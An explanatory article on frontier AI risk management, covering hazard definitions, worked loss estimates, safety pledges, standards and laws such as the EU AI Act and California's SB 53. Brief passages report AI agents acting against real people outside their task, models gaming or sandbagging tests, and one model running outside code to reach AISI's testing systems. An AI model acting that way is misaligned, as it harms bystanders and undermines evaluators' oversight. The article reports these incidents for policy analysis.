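# Risk management for frontier AI: safety standards, capability disclosure and whether they reduce harm

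## What risk management means for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write text and software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Risk management means working out what could go wrong with a product or activity, deciding how much of that danger to accept, and reducing the rest. Industries such as aviation, nuclear power and medical devices have practised it for decades. Since the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, governments and AI companies have tried to apply it to frontier AI through pledges, company policies and, more recently, laws.

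*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier models as the most capable "foundation models", which take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can then be used in many different applications. Its examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since displaced. A law that listed models by name would be out of date within months, so lawmakers often use a threshold of computing power used in training instead.

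### Hazard, risk and what remains

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, has the clearest definitions of harm, hazard and risk. Two international standards bodies wrote it for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

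A model that can write working malware is a hazard even if nobody misuses it. The risk depends on how many criminals get hold of the model, how often their attacks succeed, whether victims can limit the damage, and how bad the damage is.

A safeguard is a measure that makes harm from a model less likely or less severe, such as a filter on its answers, a limit on who may use it, a monitor for misuse, or a security control against theft. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. It is never zero, and Guide 51 does not require it to be. Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is "not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Anyone who calls a model safe has therefore made a value judgement about how much harm is acceptable. In frontier AI the developer mostly makes that judgement,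 whereas in American aviation a public regulator does.

### Five steps, with one example

The best-known general standard is ISO 31000, which ISO's *Risk management* (2026) presents as guidance for any organisation and any type of risk. A revision reached the committee-draft stage in January 2026. ISO 31000 treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes business opportunities as well as dangers, while Guide 51 considers only harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes its sequence of steps from ISO 31000 and its focus on harm from Guide 51. The resulting cycle has five steps: plan, identify, analyse, evaluate and mitigate. The paper also sketches a simple case in which criminals use AI to attack small firms with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). This case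 can be followed through all five steps with made-up numbers.

In planning, the first step, the developer decides which model and which uses to consider, including what Guide 51 calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it must cover. It also sets criteria for acceptable risk. For example, it might decide that a new model must not add more than €1 million a year to small firms' losses from ransomware. It should set that limit before it sees any results, because a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to judge the measured risk acceptable.

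Next the developer identifies how harm could occur. In the scenario from Ziosi and colleagues, a moderately resourced gang uses the model to harvest email addresses, generate the malware and write convincing phishing messages. Some techniques work forward from a hazard like this one, while others start with the harm and trace it back to possible causes.

Analysis estimates the size of the risk. The developer tests how well the model performs each stage of the attack and combines the results with outside information about gangs and victims. Suppose that without the model, gangs make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim €100,000. The expected annual loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × €100,000, or €2 million. With the model and no safeguards, attempts become cheaper and double in number, while better phishing raises the success rate to 3%. The expected annual loss rises to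 €6 million, of which the model accounts for €4 million.

In risk management, evaluation means comparing that figure with the limit. (AI researchers also use the word for a test of a model, which is part of analysis.) Four million exceeds the limit of one million, so the developer has to mitigate the risk or withhold the model.

Guide 51 ranks mitigations in order of priority: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Protection that is part of the product tends to last, whereas guards can fail and people ignore instructions. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to safe design is leaving dangerous material out of the training data. This is difficult in the ransomware case, because the coding skill that makes the model worth buying also enables it to write malware. The developer relies on guards instead, such as training the model to refuse,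 filtering its output and closing suspicious accounts. A usage policy that forbids crime counts as information for users and will do little to deter a ransomware gang.

| Imaginary case | Attempts a year | Success rate | Expected loss | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1,000 | 2% | €2 million | none |
| Model without safeguards | 2,000 | 3% | €6 million | €4 million |
| Model with safeguards | 1,200 | 2.2% | €2.64 million | €0.64 million |
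| Same safeguards, slightly worse than believed | 1,200 | 2.6% | €3.12 million | €1.12 million |

After mitigating the risk, the developer repeats the assessment to check the residual risk. The model passes at €0.64 million, but it would fail if the true success rate were 2.6% rather than 2.2%, and no test of a language model is that precise. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI therefore asks developers to leave a safety margin for weak testing, later gains in ability and safeguards that users get around. Companies often omit this margin, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

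The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had to go through such a cycle in 2026. During a test of hacking ability, it had given internet access to AI agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. In a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. As it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By 1 October it could resume most of the work. A risk plan limited to released products would not have covered this hazard, which arose during safety testing.

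### The harms in view, and the others

Most frontier AI measures target a few extreme harms. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, covers the main ones. Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Models can also find software vulnerabilities and write malicious code, and criminal and state-associated groups already use them to do so. The third harm is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as acting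 autonomously.

A good deal of harm falls outside that list. People use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, and governments or employers can use it for unlawful surveillance. Frontier AI measures mostly leave both to other rules or leave them unregulated. One reason is that Guide 51 counts injury, property damage and environmental damage as harm, and a loss of privacy or dignity fits none of these well. Another is that developers test what a model can do, such as whether it knows how to culture a pathogen. Whether surveillance is unlawful depends on who is watching whom, which such tests can't measure.

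Some harms also build up too slowly for a test to catch, and developers check many of their safeguards on short exchanges. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. In many separate chats over several months, ChatGPT had given the teenager harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

The evidence for harm from AI-generated media is robust, while the evidence for some of the extreme harms comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The case for concentrating on the extreme harms rests on severity, because a small probability of mass death can outweigh a near-certainty of smaller injuries. That choice is defensible, but victims of the smaller injuries might choose differently.

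### Why the methods of aviation and nuclear power fit badly

Mature industries put numbers on tolerable risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues point out that frontier AI developers mostly define their limits by what a model can do, using capability as a proxy for risk.

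Engineers calculate a figure like one in a billion from the failure rates of components, not by flying for a billion hours and counting the crashes. They draw a fault tree, which starts from the disaster and works down to the component failures that could cause it, then combine the failure rates. If a crash requires two independent systems to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the probability of a crash in any given hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in ten billion.

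A language model has no such list of parts, so developers cannot fill in the bottom row of the fault tree. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well, an objective that only partly matches what its makers want. Developers cannot always predict which abilities or behaviours will emerge, and they often cannot trace a behaviour to its source inside the model afterwards.

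Accident records could fill some of the gap, but there are few. Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on voluntary reports, so they over-represent events that attracted attention. There is no relevant history for loss of control. Many safeguards are also new, and their failure rates under real attack are largely unknown.

Unlike a turbine blade, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly tell a test from real use and that they exploit loopholes in tests. In experiments, some have performed below their real ability. During an AISI cyber test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model kept trying to cheat. It even wrote and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. When a model fails a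 test of dangerous ability, the tester therefore has to ask whether it could not do the task or merely did not do it on that occasion.

The older methods still have some use. Researchers have adapted techniques from aerospace and nuclear safety to AI, and have built risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack. The approach suits cybercrime because analysts can start from real attacks and losses, as in the ransomware example. The calculations are least reliable for the rare catastrophes that most frontier AI measures are supposed to prevent.

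### Acting early or acting late

Governments thus face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities from month to month, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and major legislation typically takes years. A government may lock in useless or harmful rules by acting early, or leave people exposed while it waits for conclusive evidence.

Rules written too early can become outdated. Rules that identify risky models by the computing power used in training looked sensible when bigger training runs were the main way to make better models. Developers then learned to improve results by letting a model use more computing power while it answers, which such rules do not count. Waiting can also cause harm, some of it permanent. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, nobody can recall it, even if later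 tests show that it is dangerous.

Bommasani and colleagues offer a partial answer to this dilemma. They argue that policymakers should not wait for observed harm, and should also draw on modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies. They also favour rules that generate evidence, such as requirements to disclose test results and report harmful events. Such rules do less damage than most if they turn out to be mistaken. A government can learn from disclosure what companies already know, but it must still decide what to require before an accident record exists.

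### From a rule to a harm prevented

A safety rule, whether a law or a voluntary pledge, reduces harm only if it changes what a company does, the change produces a working safeguard, and the safeguard prevents harm that would otherwise have happened. If each of these three steps had a 70% chance of happening, independently of the others, all three would happen about 34% of the time. Disclosure rules require more steps, because someone outside the company has to read what it publishes and be able to act on it before anything changes.

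A rule can fail to change conduct because the company ignores it, complies only on paper, or was already doing what it requires. Competition can discourage compliance, since a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Companies can also structure their products to fall outside the legal category a rule covers. A rule that applies only on public release does not cover the models a developer uses internally, which are often its most advanced.

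Developers can make an honest effort to build a safeguard and still end up with one that does not work. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's December 2025 announcement of AISI's first trends report, reports that AISI's testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tested. The time they needed to find a general method of getting round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Several hours will put off a casual user but is not much of an obstacle to a determined group, which needs to succeed only once and can then share the method.

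A safeguard can work as intended and still prevent no harm. A criminal refused by one company's model can switch to an open-weight model and remove its protections. A would-be poisoner who lacks the materials and laboratory skill would fail even with a model's advice, and researchers find it hard to say how often attacks fail because of such practical barriers. Harm can also occur in ways that no one thought to guard against. Bommasani and colleagues accept that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm, and they want governments to collect reports of what goes wrong once models are in use.

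## Pledges, technical standards and laws: who must do what

Until recently, frontier AI developers' main reason to follow safety rules was reputation. They signed pledges, and nobody could easily sue them for breaking one. Technical standards added some pressure from customers, who may ask a supplier for a certificate. Laws began to apply only in August 2025, first in the European Union and then in California and South Korea. These laws took much of their content from the pledges.

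### Pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test models before release, partly with outside experts. They also promised to protect model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) from theft and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies signed the pledge that September. The pledge did not specify how much testing was enough or who would check. The companies intended it to last until regulation covered roughly the same issues.

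The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, went further. The signatories came from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as well as Europe and North America. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, each was to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. As written, this promise is stronger than anything in the American laws that followed, but each company chose its own thresholds, and no outside body had authority to decide whether a model had crossed one.

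The G7 countries took a milder approach, agreeing a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 under the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, launched a reporting framework to go with it. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their models and so on, and the OECD publishes the answers without grading them. Readers can at least compare companies on the same questions, which is hard with documents that each company designs for itself.

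The pledges' most lasting effect may be on legislation. California's frontier AI law, reproduced in the AGORA database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), made it compulsory to publish a safety framework. The legislature wrote in the law that major developers had already made this normal practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

### Technical standards

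ISO and IEC, which also published Guide 51, released ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, and a company can pay an auditor to certify that it follows the standard. The auditor looks for written policies, people responsible for them, a process for assessing the effects of AI systems and a routine for correcting mistakes. The certificate covers this management system and is not evidence that a particular model is safe. The companion document ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, applies the ISO 31000 risk management cycle to AI. It offers only guidance, so auditors can't certify a company against it.

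The usual reference in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists twelve risks, including confidently stated false answers and assistance with chemical and biological weapons, and suggests actions for each. Both documents are voluntary.

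Most of this material suits narrow AI, meaning systems built for one job. A hospital that buys software to spot tumours in X-rays knows who will use it, on which patients, and what harm a missed tumour would do. It can run the software on old scans, count the errors and decide whether the rate is acceptable. A frontier developer sells the same model to hospitals, banks, programmers and, without knowing it, criminals. The developer therefore has no useful answer to the natural first question in a risk assessment, which is what the system is for.

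The standards also let each organisation set its own limit on risk. That is reasonable for a hospital, which is overseen by medical regulators, but less so for an AI developer that has no regulator. A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without any rule for when to withhold a model, and NIST's profile lists the right dangers but doesn't set a level of risk at which to stop. Standards bodies also take years to agree on a text, and the 2023 documents predate AI agents that work for hours on their own.

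Standards can still acquire legal weight indirectly. A large developer in California must explain in its safety framework how it incorporates national and international standards. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies to align with ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's generative AI profile for this purpose. In the EU, a developer that follows an officially adopted European standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act.

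### The laws

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not. These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to enforce the duties began on 2 August 2026.

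Developers can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, but they must comply with the Act either way. A developer that signs can use the Code to show that it meets the Act's requirements, while one that refuses must persuade the Commission in some other way. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission can still find a signatory in breach, because signing does not create the presumption of compliance that an official standard would.

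California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. According to the text reproduced by AGORA, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Every developer of such a model must publish a short report with each new release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, which the law limits to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

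SB 53 is a weaker version of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what the legislature removed from the earlier bill, including a duty to build in a full shutdown switch, safety requirements that applied before training began, and annual outside audits. Critics had called the shutdown duty technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source development.

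New York similarly scaled back its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the deployment of any frontier model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a provision that the Future of Privacy Forum notes has no equivalent in SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after securing amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

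Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the only one of the three state laws to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In early June, the law firm expected Governor JB Pritzker to sign it soon. By late July, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, listed SB 315 among existing state statutes. Acts that pass in Illinois's spring session take effect on the following 1 January unless they name another date.

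Part of South Korea's broad AI Basic Act applies to developers of the most powerful AI systems. Since 22 January 2026, they have had to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, run a process for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. A government decree sets the computing threshold at 10²⁶ operations and adds conditions about how advanced and risky the system is.

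| Law | Computing and revenue tests | Safety framework | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission; no revenue test | Code signatories write one, follow it, send it to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where needed | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; framework duty only above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow | 1 January 2026 |
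| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations; framework duty only above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's law | Similar to California's law, plus third-party audits | State default for acts of 2026: 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ operations and further conditions; no revenue test for safety duties | Must run a risk-management system and report to the ministry; no duty to publish | 22 January 2026 |

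### One developer under five laws

A hypothetical company called Tessel releases its first big model in early 2027 and sells it in all five places. The initial training run used 8 × 10²⁵ operations. Tessel then used another 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good answers. The company earned $300 million in 2026.

In the EU, Tessel's model is at twelve times the threshold, so all the duties for systemic risk apply, whatever the company's revenue.

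Tessel is a frontier developer under California's SB 53. Its first training run alone was below the computing threshold, but the law also counts later training, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Tessel has to publish a report with the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need a safety framework, because it earned less than $500 million. New York's framework requirement has the same revenue threshold, so it does not apply to Tessel either. Illinois's law follows the same approach, so Tessel's duties there are probably similar. In South Korea, the model meets the computing threshold, but it is covered only if it also meets the decree's other conditions.

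If Tessel earns $600 million in 2027, then from 2028 it must write, publish and follow a safety framework in California and New York, even if it still sells the same model. The revenue test spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could train the most capable model in the world without California requiring it to have a framework.

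The main bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would narrow this gap. Introduced in July 2026, it would require a framework from developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million in that time. If Tessel has spent $1.5 billion, it would need a framework and an annual outside audit from the start.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

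Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test, before release, whether each new model can help someone develop biological weapons. If the developer broke that promise before 2026, it could face bad press and perhaps some angry employees. A regulator might have tried to treat the framework as deceptive advertising, but that is a difficult case to make about an internal testing policy.

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If the developer skips a test promised in that framework, it has broken state law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty in court. If it also announces that it followed the framework, it has probably broken the law a second time, because SB 53 bans materially false statements about compliance, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. If the developer makes a material change to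 the framework, such as removing the test, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A developer can, however, openly delete a promise from its framework. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and risks from models used inside the company. The developer mostly chooses what to do about each one. California's attorney general can therefore ask whether a company followed its framework, but has little basis for asking whether the framework was adequate. This also gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague language, because a promise to "consider the results when deciding" is much harder to breach than a promise not to release a model until it passes its tests.

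European law gives developers less room to set their own requirements. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice must also follow its own framework, but the EU AI Act itself requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The Commission can decide that a framework is too weak even if the developer has followed it fully.

### The American federal position

No federal law imposes comparable duties, and President Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 he signed an executive order that invites developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

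A broader accord followed on 29 September, after a summer in which AI systems had broken into outside computer networks. Trump signed it at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that it contains four voluntary steps for the companies. These include adopting "robust internal controls", having an independent auditor assess whether the controls work, and setting up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The president still opposes federal legislation, although the accord mentions perhaps turning the steps into law over time.

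The accord resembles the 2023 pledges, with more detail about auditors and boards, but the law has changed since then. Most of the signatories sell frontier models in California and Europe, where they already have binding duties on some of the same subjects. The accord's practical effect depends a good deal on whether those duties survive, and Congress could remove California's.

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, but the president cannot override state law alone. In a December 2025 executive order, the president directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but those laws remain in force unless a judge or Congress removes them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has fought each federal attempt to override state AI laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase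 State AI* (2026).

The most serious attempt in Congress began on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have placed duties much like California's on developers with revenue above $500 million, and added audits by federally licensed organisations. In exchange, it would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model, but not laws on how people use AI. Trahan's office said that the California, New York and Illinois laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and pre-empting it.

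The sponsors argue for a single rule because companies build these models in one state and people use them in all fifty. One opponent, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor of state protection into a federal ceiling. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Republican Representative Chip Roy called pre-emption a "non-starter".

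Obernolte and Trahan followed their June draft with a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only the draft's frontier-model part. It was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill would override state law on fewer subjects than the draft. States could no longer impose duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, external audits or incident reporting, but they could still regulate other aspects of AI development. Trahan's summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as laws it would override, and doesn't mention the three-year limit that was in the June draft.

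Federal rules can spare companies duplicate work without completely overriding state law. SB 53 allows California's emergency services office to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. A company would then file one report, and California would keep its law. The same approach could work for frameworks and audits, but it would not help a company that objects to the strictest state's rules themselves rather than to the duplicate work.

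In October Politico published a third proposal, a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would override roughly the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act. The two differ most in how the government could stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model by written order, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, and the developer could then challenge the order. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to first persuade a federal court that the danger was foreseeable, imminent and above thresholds of deaths or damage like California's, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

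Both routes lead to a judge, but they differ in whether the model stays in use during the case. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model does to its developer and users, but would not have to weigh the harm of leaving it in use. He also finds that the draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, and that it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or safety.

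One argument for the slower route is that a commerce secretary who can switch off a company's main product can also threaten to do so for political reasons. Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch. He also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. But if the government can block a model only after a court case, the block will often come too late, particularly for open-weight models. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

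None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Smith argued in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that the November midterm elections could bring a federal standard closer but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

### Is disclosure enough?

SB 53 and the laws modelled on it mainly require companies to disclose how they manage risk, and leave most decisions about how to manage it to the companies. A report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defended this approach in October 2026, and the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, takes a similar view. They argue mainly that prescriptive rules become outdated too quickly. If SB 53 had named a particular test of hacking ability in 2025, developers might soon have been running it only because the law required it.

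*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, offers a more interventionist defence. Using an approach from Bommasani and colleagues, it argues that because companies hold most of the expertise, the law should trust them to design their own practices while giving public bodies the information to check them. The report accepts that California still needs stronger outside evaluation and that further measures should follow SB 53. One contributor now works for the state office that receives the incident reports, and others have joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

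Critics, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, object that companies set their own standards. One developer might add safeguards once a model gives a biology student useful help with a pathogen. Another might wait until the model can guide an untrained person through the whole process, and both could comply fully with SB 53. Publication lets outsiders see the difference, but customers choose a model mainly for its price and ability, and the people who might die in an epidemic have no part in the sale.

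The argument about outdated rules is strong against details fixed in a statute, such as the disclosure laws' computing thresholds, but weaker against rules that an agency can revise. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), for example, would have a new official in the Commerce Department write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The bill is less flexible about which models it covers, because the official could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to produce dangerous abilities with less computing power, only Congress could extend the rules to smaller models.

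Minimum requirements also need a standard for acceptable risk, and the FRONTIER Act's is surprisingly permissive. A model's safeguards are adequate if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year, and a popular model could easily bring its users more than that, so it would pass. By contrast, British nuclear regulators treat a risk above their upper limit as unacceptable in normal circumstances, however much electricity the plant would produce.

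## How danger levels are tied to required safeguards

A developer can set a limit on risk but cannot measure a model's risk directly. Most safety frameworks therefore use if-then rules, which require specific safeguards if a model has a specific capability. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, the rule might require filters that attackers rarely get past and security good enough to stop thieves from copying the model. The developer can test for both the capability and the safeguards, and it can write the rule before it knows how capable its next model will be.

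### From a tolerated risk to a required safeguard

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a full account of how to build a rule that ties danger levels to required safeguards. The framework, from the non-profit SaferAI, borrows heavily from aviation and nuclear power.

The developer starts with a risk tolerance, the highest probability it will accept of a harm of a given severity. Campos and colleagues prefer to state this per year and in money or lives, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing $500 million in damage. If the severity is hard to quantify, they would accept a probability for a described scenario. They think regulators should set the tolerance, as regulators do for aircraft. In early 2025, they knew of no AI developer that had stated a risk tolerance in this form.

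The next stage is a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to the harm. For a cyberattack, the steps might be finding a flaw in a company's software, writing code to exploit it, getting into the network and doing damage before anyone notices. The developer estimates how much the AI model improves an attacker's chances at each step. Some of the numbers come from past attacks, and experts have to guess the rest. For example, Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a gang's chance of planting malware in a large American company by ten percentage points.

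Those tasks then become a test, and Campos and colleagues call its score a "key risk indicator", a measurable proxy for danger. The developer picks the score at which it must act, which for most purposes is the capability threshold. The developer should also watch for signs of danger outside the company, such as criminals using language models more.

The matching "key control indicator" measures how well the safeguards work, and it has a threshold too. One such indicator might be how hard the model is to steal, and another how often users get around its safety rules. For a model that could do serious harm by itself, Campos and colleagues also want positive evidence that it won't. They knew of no method that could give strong evidence of this for a language model.

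In their fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million of damage below 1% a year. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a later SaferAI study, adds that the risk model should justify each pairing of a trigger with a safeguard. Otherwise nobody can explain why the trigger is 60% rather than 40% or 80%.

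Since both indicators can be wrong, the rule needs a safety margin. The developer sets the trigger below the point where it thinks the danger begins, and requires stronger safeguards than it calculates it needs.

If the safeguards fall short, Campos and colleagues want development to stop until they are good enough. To make a halt less disruptive, they propose that the developer do most of the risk management work before the main training run. The developer can forecast from earlier models which thresholds the next one will cross, and start building the safeguards then. A company that waits for the test results may end up with an expensive finished model that it can't release.

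The usual objection to a mandatory stop is that rivals will carry on. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its own commitment to pause for this reason, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others pressed ahead without strong protections. That could be true, but some rival is nearly always pressing ahead, so a rule that exempts developers in that situation would rarely stop anyone.

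OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a narrower exception, which lets OpenAI relax a safeguard if it confirms that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

### A worked example with invented numbers

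Suppose ten groups a year make a serious attempt at a biological attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year, or one a century on average. A new model without safeguards would raise each group's chance to 0.5% and the expected number to 0.05 a year, an increase of 0.04. The developer has decided that its model may add no more than 0.004 a year, or one extra attack every 250 years.

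When a safeguard stops an assisted attempt, the group loses the model's help but carries on by itself with the old 0.1% chance. If the safeguards stop a share *s* of assisted attempts, then:

added successes per year = 10 × (0.005 − 0.001) × (1 − *s*) = 0.04 × (1 − *s*)

For the result to be 0.004 or less, *s* must be at least 0.9. The safeguards have to stop nine in ten assisted attempts, and this is the threshold for the control indicator. Different guesses give different answers:

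| Invented assumptions | Added successes a year without safeguards | Share of assisted attempts to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Original guesses | 0.04 | 90% |
| Model raises success only to 0.2% | 0.01 | 60% |
| Model raises success to 1% | 0.09 | 95.6% |
| Twenty attempts a year | 0.08 | 95% |
| Twenty attempts a year and 1% success | 0.18 | 97.8% |
| Tolerance of 0.001 | 0.04 | 97.5% |

Raising the requirement from 90% to 97.8% means safeguards can let through only about two assisted attempts in a hundred, instead of ten.

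The calculation also shows how a safety margin helps when tests overestimate the safeguards. If tests suggest that the safeguards stop 90% of attempts but they actually stop 80%, the model adds 0.008 successes a year, twice the tolerance. A developer that requires 95% in testing can overestimate them by five percentage points and still keep within its limit.

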